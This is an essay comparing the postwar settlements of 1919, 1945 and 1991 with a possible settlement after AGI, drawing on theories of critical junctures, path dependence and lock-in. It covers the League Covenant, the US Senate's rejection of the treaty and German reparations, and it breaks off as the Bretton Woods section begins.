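# The postwar settlements of 1919, 1945 and 1991, compared with a possible settlement after AGI

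## What a postwar settlement is and how it can constrain later decades

A postwar settlement consists of the treaties, institutions and informal bargains that the leading states use to set the rules of international politics after a major conflict. The peace treaty is often the smaller part of a settlement, which also covers who will lend to whom, which governments sit on which council, and what the winners promise not to do with their strength. In *After Victory*, the political scientist Ikenberry (2000) identifies 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as years when newly powerful states had the chance to remake the rules, and notes that many observers would add the end of the Cold War.

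Successive postwar settlements covered more of the world. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 mainly concerned continental Europe. In 1815 the negotiators at Vienna also dealt with colonies and the world outside Europe, and the settlements of 1919 and 1945 were global. The winners also intervened more in the internal affairs of the defeated countries over time, and after 1945 they occupied and rebuilt Germany and Japan.

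A successful settlement produces an international order, which is the set of rules, institutions and expectations that govern relations among states at a given time. Governments can ratify a treaty without creating an order that matches it. Once an order exists, it can outlast the circumstances that produced its founding texts.

Most of the evidence here comes from five episodes: the Paris peace conference of 1919, the Bretton Woods conference on money in 1944, the San Francisco conference on the United Nations Charter in 1945, the failed talks on atomic energy in 1946, and the end of the Cold War between 1989 and 1991. They have drawn new interest because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual work that people do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on the very long run, raises the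 possibility that AGI would quite suddenly turn an open future into one whose course seems clear. No police force makes a great power keep promises made by earlier governments, so whether the old settlements can teach us anything about such a change depends on how they came to bind anyone.

### Windows

In ordinary years, a foreign minister who wanted to redesign world trade or collective security would fail, because existing treaties, alliances and domestic interests leave too little room for change. After a great war those constraints loosen for a while, and the same proposal may become an international charter.

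Political scientists call such a window a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or afterwards to affect some outcome of interest. The period must be short relative to what follows, so a decade can count if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the next year.

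Under this definition, a window belongs to a particular institution. A country's party system may be wide open to change while its constitution continues undisturbed, so a claim that 1945 was a window must name the institution. A period also counts as a window if people could have changed the rules and seriously considered it, but then returned to the old arrangement. A comparison that omits such periods will draw its lessons only from the successes, so the atomic talks of 1946 belong in it alongside Bretton Woods.

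One measure of how much a window mattered is temporal leverage, which is how long a choice's effects last divided by how long the window lasted. Capoccia and Kelemen use the example of Germany in January 1933, relying on the historian Henry Ashby Turner's account of the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner counted barely a dozen people whose decisions were decisive that month, and he concluded that they could still have put a military government in power instead. The regime that followed lasted twelve years, or 144 months, so the one-month window had a temporal leverage of 144.

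Duration alone would mislead, because any choice from the remote past would score high. So Capoccia and Kelemen take the logarithm of the ratio and combine it with a second measure, the probability jump. Let P₀ be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the window, and P₁ its probability once the window has closed. The jump is then

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)

which rewards both a large rise and a finish close to certainty. A decision that lifts an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, years in advance, scores about 0.33. A decision hours beforehand that lifts it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, even though it looks more dramatic. Nobody can measure such probabilities for 1919 or 1945, of course. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as a way to make arguments between historians more explicit, and they do not suggest that anyone should go and calculate scores.

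Even as a rough guide, the concept of a critical juncture excludes some important changes. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it takes precedence over national law. The rulings mattered a great deal, but national judges and governments did not all accept them until 1979. The court also had a steady flow of cases and an interest in extending its authority, so if it had not ruled then, it could well have done so a few years later. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore doubt that those sixteen years were a critical juncture.

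### How an early choice persists

A window of opportunity explains why a choice was possible, but not why it lasts. The usual term for this persistence is path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make later departures from it difficult or unlikely. Some writers use the term to mean little more than that history matters, but Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, confines it to processes with increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive compared with the alternatives.

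He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of red on the first draw is one in two. A red first ball raises the chance of red on the second draw to two in three, a change of almost 17 percentage points, whereas a black one lowers it to one in three. If the next two balls are also red, the chance rises to three in four and then four in five. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 60 of them red, drawing another red raises the red share only from 60 per cent to about 60.4. The final mixture can be nearly anything, and the early draws, which are pure luck, influence it most.

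A few powerful people write a peace treaty, whereas chance determines the outcome in an urn model of path dependence. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers drift towards one side of the road through many small accidents. Capoccia and Kelemen respond with the actual history of driving in Europe. The authorities in Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Low Countries, Switzerland, Germany, Poland, Russia and much of Spain and Italy. Increasing returns can explain why drivers stayed on the right after the armies had gone home, but political and military power put them there.

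Four mechanisms do the most to make international institutions hard to change, and the most visible is the amendment rule, the procedure by which members can change the founding text. If the rule requires unanimity, every member has a veto. If it requires a large majority or the consent of particular members, a small group can still block changes. Founders often want this. Pierson draws on the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that the people who design a public agency know their rivals may soon run the government, so they make the design hard for anyone to alter, including themselves. Founders can also benefit from limiting their own power. A king who can seize his subjects' wealth at will rules a poorer country than a king who has given parliament control over taxes. The drawback is that a member that did well out of the original bargain can go on defending it long after the reasons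 for it have disappeared.

Organisations and interests also grow up around a rule, and the European Court of Justice is again an example. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, let national courts refer questions of European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. National judges found the European court a useful ally in domestic battles, and litigants used it to attack policies they disliked at home. The court received a stream of cases, from which it could build case law for bolder judgments later. None of these groups had to care about European integration to use the procedure, but each use strengthened the court. Capoccia and Kelemen count this obscure clause as a real critical juncture, and the court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964 as something less.

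Some evidence exists on how long organisations can last once they are large. The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point since the 1830s enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more after their founding. Her sample leaves out associations that never grew, so it is better evidence of how long established organisations last than of a new one's prospects.

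Sunk costs are probably the mechanism that people name most readily. Economists use the term for money already spent, which a sensible person ignores when choosing what to do next. Pierson argues nearly the opposite, that past spending can give a government good reason to keep its current system. A government that has trained its officials in one set of procedures and built its ministries to fit them still benefits from that spending every year. To switch, it would have to pay all the set-up costs of an alternative, and learn to run it, before seeing any benefit. Staying can therefore be rational even when the other system would have been better from the start.

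Expectations can also hold a settlement in place. A government deciding which currency to hold in reserve, or which tribunal to take a dispute to, does well to choose what it expects other governments to choose, and its choice helps make that expectation correct. Where this is the only obstacle, change can be fairly easy, because everyone just has to move at once. Pierson mentions the British government's switch to metric measures, where the costs were modest and the state could order the move. States have no government above them to give such an order, so a convention among them may survive even when most of them would prefer another.

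Some economists think bad paths of this kind are rare. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that if one option is clearly better in the long run, investors who expect to profit from it will support it through its unprofitable early years. Pierson accepts that this argument has force in markets but says it applies much less to institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for one. Politicians also look to the next election, and those who leave an established path face the difficulties now while somebody else gets the benefits later. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

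That reply is persuasive for domestic politics. It is somewhat weaker for treaties, because Pierson himself names international relations as an area where models of competition are useful. Rival states punish bad arrangements by arming or leaving. Path dependence among states should therefore be real but easier to break than inside a country with courts and police. A rule's survival is also poor evidence of its quality, since it may survive only because states would lose too much by leaving.

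### Why a victor would bind itself

This helps explain why states find it hard to leave an institution, but not why the strongest state would join one. Ikenberry starts from that question. In his account, a state that wins a great war suddenly gains a great deal of power and has three choices. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win one dispute after another. It can abandon them and withdraw. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

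A postwar settlement can produce three kinds of order. In a balance-of-power order, states arm or form alliances against any state that becomes threatening, and the alliances dissolve when the threat ends. In a hegemonic order, one dominant state keeps the others in line with rewards and threats. In a constitutional order, agreed institutions limit what any member can do with a momentary advantage. The model is a country with a working constitution, where the party that loses an election accepts the result because it expects the loss to be limited and temporary. Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, quotes his summary of stable orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". The three kinds are ideal types, and Ikenberry says that no major settlement fully matches the constitutional one.

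The bargain that leads to a constitutional order works roughly as follows. A war leaves one state far ahead. It could get its way in most disputes for now, but its lead may shrink, and pressuring others each time takes a lot of resources. The weaker states fear that it will dominate them or abandon them to their neighbours. So the leading state offers to stay and to act through institutions whose rules also bind it. In return, the others accept its leadership and do not organise against it. The leading state gives up some gains now for an order that may still serve its interests when it is weaker. Ikenberry calls the leading state's side of the bargain strategic restraint.

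The weaker states also take a risk. If they expect the leader to decline, they might do better to stay out and wait for better terms. Ikenberry argues that when the gap in power is very wide, the present danger outweighs the hope of a better deal. The leader's restraint is also never complete. After 1945, he writes, the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as it could.

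From this he predicts that two conditions make a victor more likely to bind itself. The first is a wide gap in power, because the victor is then better able to give up present gains for later ones, and the other states have more reason to want its promises. The second is that the states concerned are democracies. Outsiders can observe and influence their decisions more easily, and Ikenberry thinks their commitments are harder to reverse, which makes their promises more credible. On his reading, Britain had the lead in 1815 but was dealing with monarchies that could not commit themselves credibly, and its proposed general security guarantee failed. In 1945 the United States had a far larger lead and democratic partners, and it bound itself more thoroughly than any great power had before.

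The 1919 settlement fits Ikenberry's theory less well. The Western victors were mostly democracies, and Ikenberry judges that an institutional bargain was within reach. He blames the failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubborn convictions, the clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities, made worse by conflicts of interest among the allies. He may be right about the history, but he has only three main cases, and if one president's personality accounts for much of one of them, the cases provide few real tests of the theory. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) also doubted that such institutions really limit a hegemon's power.

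### Lock-in

Ikenberry writes of states "locking in" a favourable order, meaning that others will lose a lot by leaving it. The term has a stronger sense in the literature on AGI, where it usually appears with the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Forethought adopts the definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Some feature of the world locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The world can keep changing after lock-in. If one country became the dominant power after AGI, its form of government might change many times, and its rise could still have ruled out a great many futures. The definition has no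 sharp boundary, since people can disagree about how much uncertainty is "notable". Forethought concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, it would be a window with a large probability jump and no obvious limit on its temporal leverage.

The natural objection is that no human arrangement has ever lasted like that. Forethought replies that past flux does not guarantee future flux, and compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable while the wheel spins but the ball always ends up in one slot. The logic is fair, but it gives no reason to think that the flux is about to end. For that, the argument relies on particular technologies, such as an AGI that could enforce a constitution indefinitely.

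### Six questions for each case

The settlements of the twentieth century can show how a few governments behaved when they had unusual freedom and little time, and how their decisions constrained their successors. They cannot test a claim that a settlement would be permanent. The same six questions apply to each of these settlements and to any settlement made around AGI.

1. Who held power? Ikenberry's prediction turns on the size of the gap between the leading state and the rest, so it is not enough to know which state led.
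2. How exhausted were the parties? A worn-out government may accept terms that it would have refused a few years earlier. Its voters may also refuse to pay for enforcing them.
3. What set the deadline? Armies go home, elections come round and defeated rivals recover, and negotiators who know which of these is coming will settle for different things.
4. What had anyone planned beforehand? In a short window people choose mostly among drafts that already exist, which is one reason to look, as Capoccia and Kelemen recommend, at the options that the participants considered and rejected.
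5. Who had no part in the choice? Those without a seat still have to live under the rules, and they may see little reason to defend them later.
6. How could later governments change the result? Part of the answer is in the amendment rule. The rest is in what it would cost a member to ignore the rule or leave.

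## Paris, 1919: the League of Nations and reparations

The Paris Peace Conference opened on 18 January 1919, nearly ten weeks after the armistice with Germany, and closed a year later. Its main product was the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed on 28 June 1919. Two of the victors' decisions there strongly influenced the next decades. The first was to create the League of Nations, a standing organisation for preventing war, whose founding text, the Covenant, they drafted in eleven days in February. The second was to make Germany pay for war damage. They could not agree on the amount, so they left it to a commission that would report in 1921.

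### A conference short of time

The historian Alan Sharp's *The Paris Peace Conference and its Consequences*, published by 1914-1918-online, describes how the United States, a debtor before the war, had become the world's largest creditor and main industrial producer. The war had exhausted its partners. The British Treasury put the cost of victory at £24 billion in 1914 gold values, and the fighting had devastated an area of France and Belgium the size of Holland. Even so, President Woodrow Wilson could not dictate terms. He needed Georges Clemenceau of France and David Lloyd George of Britain, and from late March these three and Vittorio Orlando of Italy took the main decisions as the Council of Four. The American lead was also smaller than it would be in 1945, which in Roland's reading gave Wilson less to bargain with.

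The victors' power to enforce their decisions was shrinking as their soldiers went home. They could still threaten Germany with invasion, but east of the German-Polish border the new frontiers depended on local wars that they could not reliably stop. The head of the British army complained that "the Paris writ does not run". The Bolsheviks held Moscow and Petrograd and were fighting a civil war, and in March communists took power in Hungary too. Much of central Europe was hungry, partly because the Allies kept up their naval blockade of Germany after the armistice. They began to let food through in March and lifted the blockade only in July, once Germany had ratified the treaty.

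Elections held before the conference also limited what the leaders could agree to. Lloyd George's coalition won in December 1918 after a campaign that led voters to expect enormous German payments. In the United States, the November elections had given the Republicans control of the Senate, whose consent Wilson would need for any treaty.

The Paris conference began without an agreed order of business. In November 1918 the French had proposed following the example of 1814 and 1815, when the victors first made terms with the enemy and then held a wider congress on everything else. They put the League last, which was unlikely to please Wilson. The other governments ignored the plan and offered no alternative. By mid-March the Council of Ten, in which the heads of government sat with their foreign ministers, had met 72 times and created 58 subcommittees without settling the main questions.

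This muddle affected the terms of the treaty. The expert commissions expected the Allies to bargain with Germany later, so they asked for as much as they could to leave room for concessions. The Allies never held these negotiations. Their leaders remembered how the French diplomat Talleyrand had divided the victors in 1815, and the historian Susanne Brandt adds that they feared the effect of German arguments on individual delegates. They invited the Germans to Paris only at the end of April, handed over a draft on 7 May and accepted comments in writing. On 22 June they gave the German government twenty-four hours to agree or face war. The commissions' opening demands had often gone into the final text unchanged. Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat at the conference, thought that many of the less reasonable clauses would never have been included if anyone had known that no negotiation would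 follow.

Germany and Bolshevik Russia, the two most populous states in Europe, had no part in writing the settlement. The smaller victors had seats in a plenary conference that met only nine times. Two commissions heard campaigners for women's suffrage after several refusals. Ho Chi Minh tried and failed to submit the case for Vietnam, and the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist movement in India, could not win recognition in Paris either.

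### Drafting the Covenant

The League was among the best-prepared items on the agenda. A British committee under the judge Walter Phillimore reported on plans for it in March 1918. A French commission followed in June, and in December the South African general Jan Smuts published *The League of Nations: A Practical Suggestion*. Since September 1917 Wilson's adviser Edward House had also been running the Inquiry, a group of about 150 American scholars and assistants who compiled maps, statistics and reports for the peace talks. They worked mostly on borders and economic questions.

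In a statement that *The Spectator* (1928) reported, Wilson said that House had amended the Phillimore report and that he himself had rewritten it, then revised it again after reading Smuts and Lord Robert Cecil, the leading British advocate of a League. *The Spectator* regarded Phillimore's committee as the main source of the final Covenant, while Milestone Documents' *Covenant of the League of Nations* puts more weight on Smuts, and both can be right. The two delegations' legal advisers, David Hunter Miller and Cecil Hurst, merged the American and British ideas into a single draft, which the conference's League commission worked from.

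The commission began on 3 February with Wilson in the chair. Four days later a newspaper cable from Paris, *A Practical Scheme*, reported agreement on all the vital principles, and on 14 February Wilson presented a full draft to the conference. Moving this fast would have been hard without an existing text. The speed also suited Wilson, who was about to leave for Washington and wanted the Covenant inside the peace treaty, where no government could sign one without the other. Lansing, his secretary of state, would have gone more slowly. A chapter in his *The Peace Negotiations* (1921) concerns passing a resolution on the League instead of a complete covenant.

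The delegates had serious disagreements during the eleven days of drafting. The French wanted a League with enough military force to hold Germany to the treaty. Britain and the United States refused because neither Parliament nor Congress would give up control over when its troops went to war. The delegates also dropped a provision in Wilson's first draft for automatic war against any member that broke its promises. The smaller states, led by the Belgian foreign minister, Paul Hymans, won four seats on the League's Council alongside the great powers' five permanent seats.

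Japan asked for a statement of racial equality. When that failed, its delegates offered a milder phrase about the equality of nations, and in April eleven of the seventeen commission members present supported it. Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. Anita Ziegerhofer, in 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations* (2019), attributes the defeat to the British Dominions, while Milestone Documents attributes it to American immigration policy.

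### How the Covenant worked

Articles 12 to 15 of the League Covenant required members in a dispute that risked war to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the League Council, and to wait three months after the decision before fighting. The Council had six months to report. If all its members other than the parties agreed on the report, every League member undertook not to go to war with a side that complied. If any of them dissented, members regained their freedom to act. The Covenant therefore delayed war more than it banned it, since an aggressor with one ally on the Council could, in principle, fight legally after nine months.

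Under Article 10 of the League's Covenant, members promised to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against external aggression. But the Council could only advise on how to keep that promise, and a government could reject the advice.

Article 16 set out the League's sanctions. A member that went to war in breach of the dispute procedure automatically counted as having committed an act of war against all the others, who had to cut off trade and finance with it at once. The Council could only recommend military action. The economic sanctions were also weaker than they looked because each member judged for itself whether a breach had occurred, as Ziegerhofer explains.

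Article 5 of the Covenant required unanimous decisions in both the Council and the Assembly, where every member had a vote. The exceptions were procedural matters and cases for which the Covenant set a different rule. The most important such rule excluded the parties' own votes when the Council or Assembly reported on a dispute under Article 15.

The League's founders foresaw that the settlement might need revision, so Article 19 of the Covenant let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable" or conditions that endangered peace. The Assembly had to be unanimous, so a state that had gained land in 1919 could block even this advice. States with territorial claims never got a border reviewed under Article 19.

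The Covenant itself was formally a little easier to change. Under Article 26, an amendment needed ratification by every Council member and by a majority of the Assembly, so each Council member had a veto. The Council had eight members at first, because the United States never took its seat, and fourteen by 1938. A member that refused to accept a ratified amendment had to leave the League.

According to *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, annotated by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the amendments that took effect were mostly administrative. They changed how members shared expenses, added references to the new world court and settled election rules for the temporary Council seats. Starting in 1921, the Assembly also adopted changes to the sanctions article, but these still lacked the ratifications they needed when the League closed. A 1921 proposal to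 set a 22-month deadline for ratifying amendments also never took effect.

### The Senate's rejection

Under the US constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Wilson met strong Republican opposition when he went home in February, and after he returned to Paris the commission made several changes to the Covenant to meet American objections. Members could now leave on two years' notice, the Council could not rule on purely domestic matters, and the Covenant recognised the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing US policy of opposing European interference in the western hemisphere.

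That was not enough for Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee. He wanted to attach reservations to the treaty, above all one stating that Article 10 did not oblige the United States to use force unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson thought this would destroy the article's promise and told his supporters to vote against any treaty with Lodge's reservations. On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with reservations by 55 votes to 39, and without them by 53 to 38. In the last vote, on 19 March 1920, senators supported a version with reservations by 49 to 35, which was seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

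Most of the senators voting in March 1920 were ready to join the League in some form. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state wins acceptance by offering to bind itself. Wilson made that offer, but the Senate wanted looser terms, and he preferred no agreement to theirs. His tactic of putting the Covenant inside the peace treaty with Germany also failed, because senators who disliked the League rejected the whole treaty. The United States never joined the League, although the Covenant called for the American president to summon its first meetings.

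In 1921 the United States made a separate peace with Germany that kept the economic rights of the Versailles treaty without its security obligations. France lost the most from this. Clemenceau had dropped his demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany partly because Wilson and Lloyd George offered to defend France against an unprovoked German attack. The British promise depended on the American one, so both lapsed when the Senate did not approve the American guarantee.

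### Manchuria and Abyssinia

The League handled some small crises well, including a dispute between Sweden and Finland over the Åland Islands and a clash between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. But of 24 disputes that came before the Council between 1921 and 1936, Ziegerhofer counts only five as successfully settled, all involving small or medium-sized countries.

On 18 September 1931 Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria from China. In October the Council tried to set a date for Japan to withdraw. Thirteen members voted in favour, but Japan's vote against blocked the decision because the Council was not yet acting under Article 15. China then used Article 15 and took the dispute to the Assembly. A committee of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton investigated, and on 24 February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan, whose lone opposing vote no longer counted. By then, seventeen months after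 the invasion began, Japan had already set up a client state called Manchukuo.

League members refused to recognise the new regime, but they imposed no sanctions. Article 16 applied only to a member that had resorted to war, and Japan had never declared war. This gave governments that did not want a confrontation in East Asia a respectable legal reason to avoid one. Japan gave notice a month later that it would leave the League.

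Such reasoning was much harder to apply to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935. Council members found Italy in breach of the Covenant on 7 October, and economic sanctions followed. But the sanctions did not cover oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly worked out a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, but the plan collapsed when it leaked to the press. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and League members lifted the sanctions in July.

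The League's design did real harm in the Manchurian crisis. The unanimity rule deprived the Council of its best chance to respond early, and the narrow trigger for sanctions made it easy to do nothing afterwards. The League's failure over Ethiopia is harder to blame on its rules, because the procedure produced a clear verdict in under a week. Britain and France held back mainly because they hoped for Italian help against Germany. American absence probably mattered too, since American companies could have kept selling oil to Italy if League members had stopped. It is much less clear that the United States would have acted more firmly as a member, given the opposition to Article 10 in the Senate.

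The League's bad rules and the great powers' unwillingness to act are linked explanations for its failure. The obligations were loose because governments would promise no more in 1919, and the US Senate rejected even these. A stricter Covenant would probably have had fewer members. On balance, the great powers' unwillingness explains more than the drafting does, but the drafting made it easier not to act, because a government could stay out of a crisis without openly breaking its word. Members could also leave the League. Germany gave notice in October 1933 and Italy in December 1937.

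### Reparations as a decision postponed

The conference wrote the League's rules almost at once but largely put off writing those for reparations. The Allies had told Germany before the armistice that it would owe compensation for damage to civilians and their property, which ruled out a demand for the whole cost of the war. In Paris, Clemenceau and Lloyd George still insisted they had a right to the full cost, and Wilson insisted they did not.

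The negotiators avoided the quarrel by using two articles. In Article 231, Germany accepted responsibility, for itself and its allies, for all the loss and damage the war had caused. In Article 232, the Allies conceded that Germany could not pay for all of it and limited their claim to certain kinds of civilian damage. At British insistence, these included pensions for servicemen and allowances for their families, which in theory nearly doubled the bill. Sharp explains that Wilson accepted this because he expected the total to be fixed, so that pensions would change only how the creditors divided it.

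The Treaty of Versailles did not set a total for reparations. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)*, the creditors disagreed about the amount, and some argued that it had to depend on damage that nobody had yet assessed. Any figure that Germany might plausibly pay would also have disappointed French and British voters. So Article 233 gave a Reparation Commission until 1 May 1921 to determine the sum and draw up a thirty-year payment schedule. Under Article 234 the commission could postpone payments, but it could not cancel any part of the debt without specific authority from the governments represented on it, which gave each creditor something close to a veto over any reduction.

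Article 231 became known as the "war guilt" clause. Its drafters meant it to establish liability and used the same wording in the Austrian and Hungarian treaties, where it caused little stir. The German delegation's translation made Germany the "author" of the losses, and German governments then protested that the clause was a confession of guilt. This account comes from the State Department's annotators, who plainly have little patience with the German case but concede that the Allies believed the accusation and chose not to disown it.

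Setting the sum took two years. Germany had offered up to 100 billion gold marks in May 1919, most of it in instalments without interest. In June 1920 the Allied premiers provisionally settled on 269 billion. By February 1921 the creditors' claims came to 266 billion, and on 27 April the commission set the figure at 132 billion, or about £6.6 billion. The Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the German government accepted on 11 May. The payment schedule required Germany to hand over three series of bonds.

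| Series | Amount (billion gold marks) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Germany pays 6 per cent a year, covering interest and repayment |
| B | 38 | The same terms as the A bonds |
| C | 82 | The commission issues them only once it is satisfied that German payments can cover interest and repayment |

The C bonds made up more than three-fifths of the total, and Sharp writes that nobody believed Germany would ever pay them. He calls most of the headline figure "phoney money", included to mollify Allied voters. The creditors seriously expected only the 50 billion marks of the A and B bonds. Germany had offered the same capital sum through the United States on 24 April, three days before the commission announced its figure, so the two sides may have been closer than either could admit at home. The headline figure still mattered politically, and German nationalists could quote it as easily as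 French ministers could.

Enforcement soon broke down. According to the online archive German History in Documents and Images, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 after Germany missed deliveries. The German government printed money to pay workers there to refuse to work, which turned severe inflation into a currency collapse. American-led committees then produced two new payment schedules, the Dawes Plan of 1924 and its replacement, the Young Plan of 1929, which was to run until 1988. The Depression ended the Young Plan. President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year pause in 1931, and a conference at Lausanne in July 1932 replaced the remaining debt with a single payment of 3 billion marks. The encyclopedia article *World War I reparations* notes that no government ratified the Lausanne agreement, because it depended on a deal with the United States over Allied war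 debts that was never reached. By then Germany had paid about £1.1 billion, including goods, or roughly a sixth of the 1921 figure.

Postponing the decision on how much Germany would pay got the treaty signed. But it left the hardest argument until after the wartime coalition had broken up, when the United States was sending only "unofficial observers" to the reparations commission. Washington also refused to link reparations to the European Allies' own debts of £3.7 billion, four-fifths of which were owed to the United States. Without that link, France or Britain bore the loss whenever Germany's bill was reduced.

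### Keynes and his critics

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who represented the British Treasury in Paris, wrote the most famous attack on the settlement. He resigned in June 1919 and published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* that December. He called the treaty a "Carthaginian peace", after Rome's destruction of Carthage, and predicted that it would ruin Germany and drag down the rest of Europe. He thought Germany could pay at most £2 billion. He proposed counting property it had already surrendered as £500 million of this and collecting the rest in thirty interest-free instalments of £50 million.

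Later writers have sharply criticized Keynes's economics. The French economist Étienne Mantoux, whose father had interpreted for the Council of Four, replied to him in *The Carthaginian Peace*, published in 1946 after Mantoux had died in the war. He found that many of Keynes's forecasts had failed. European iron output, for example, had passed its pre-war level by 1929. He also noted that the Nazi government spent several times as much on rearmament each year as Keynes had thought Germany could pay abroad. The historian Sally Marks argued in the 1970s that the C bonds were a deliberate fiction and that German governments had lacked the will to pay more than they had lacked the means.

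The historians Max Hantke and Mark Spoerer recalculated the burden of reparations by subtracting the money Germany saved because the treaty limited its army to 100,000 men. They concluded that the net cost to the budget was much lower than people had assumed. Foreign loans also reduced the burden. Between 1924 and 1930 investors, mostly American, lent Germany about £1.27 billion, more than it ever paid in reparations, and Hitler refused to repay most of it.

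Mantoux's point about rearmament is weaker than it first looks, because Germany could pay its own arms factories in marks but needed foreign currency to pay France. To earn that currency, a country usually has to export more than it imports, and its creditors might not want the goods. Economists call this the transfer problem, and Keynes raised it again in the late 1920s. The loans of the 1920s hid the problem for a while, because Germany could pay with borrowed dollars. The "real" debt of 1921, made up of the A and B bonds, required 3 billion marks a year, or £150 million, three times the instalment Keynes had suggested. Sharp nevertheless puts the 50 billion mark total well within British and American estimates of what Germany could afford.

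Keynes's prediction of economic ruin has not held up well, though Germany never paid enough to test it properly. He was much more accurate about the politics. He wanted a modest fixed sum and the cancellation of debts among the Allies, and the lack of both kept the quarrel going for thirteen years. His book may also have done harm, as Mantoux believed, by persuading British readers that the treaty was not worth enforcing. British governments did lean towards softening the terms, while French governments preferred to apply them strictly, and Sharp judges that this mixture undermined both policies.

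### What outlived the League

The League's Assembly voted to dissolve the organisation in April 1946. The United Nations, whose planners had studied the League's failures, had already been set up to replace it. Several parts of the League carried on. Today's International Court of Justice succeeded the Permanent Court of International Justice. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which the Versailles treaty also created, became a United Nations agency and still sets standards for working conditions.

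The ILO is unusual in that each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote separately. A two-thirds majority can adopt a labour convention, so no single member can block one, but the convention binds only the states that ratify it. The ILO also asked far less of governments than the League, whose members promised to defend one another, including Ethiopia. The United States stayed out of the League but joined the ILO in 1934. The conference that created both bodies lasted about a year. The League existed for 26 years, while the ILO has lasted more than 100, so the ILO's temporal leverage, meaning its lifespan relative to the time spent negotiating it, is already about four times the League's.

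The mandates had the most visible effects. Under Article 22 of the Covenant, the victors took over ten former German and Ottoman territories as trustees for peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", and reported to the League each year. They divided these into fifteen mandates of three classes. The A mandates were Arab lands supposedly close to independence, the B mandates were mostly in central Africa, and the C mandates could be run as part of the holder's own territory. Britain and France took the largest share, and Sharp calls the system "a rather thin veneer for an imperial carve-up". The wishes of the A communities were supposed to be a "principal consideration" in choosing who ruled them, but the Allied leaders made the choice at San Remo in April 1920.

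Iraq was the only mandate to become an independent member of the League, but many of the mandates' borders lasted. Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Jordan grew out of the Ottoman mandates. Rwanda and Burundi are separate from Tanzania today because Belgium received Ruanda and Urundi while Britain kept the rest of German East Africa. On 7 May 1919, the day they handed the Germans their draft treaty, four governments decided to give South Africa the mandate for South-West Africa. South Africa held the territory until it became independent as Namibia in 1990.

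The peace treaty that lasted longest was the Treaty of Lausanne, which replaced the Treaty of Sèvres. The Allies had imposed Sèvres on the Ottoman sultan in 1920, but within two years Mustafa Kemal's nationalist army had made it unenforceable. At Lausanne in 1922 and 1923, the Allies bargained with Kemal's representatives, returned much of the land and gave up their special privileges in Turkey. Sharp credits the result to negotiation and compromise. Kemal's victories also deserve some credit, since the Allies bargained only after they could no longer dictate terms. Armenia, whose independence the Allies had recognised at Sèvres, does not appear in the new treaty.

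## Bretton Woods, 1944: the rules for money

The peacemakers of 1919 set no common rules for currencies, and in the 1930s governments managed their currencies largely as they chose. Britain abandoned the gold standard in 1931, and the United States devalued the dollar soon afterwards. A cheaper currency makes a country's exports cheaper abroad, so each devaluation gave competitors a reason to devalue too. Germany and other countries put all dealings in foreign money under state control, and foreigners who sold goods there often had to spend the proceeds there. Britain and its empire charged one another lower tariffs than they charged outsiders. American officials came to believe that this disorder, along with the Depression and the unpaid debts of the First World War, had helped cause the Second.

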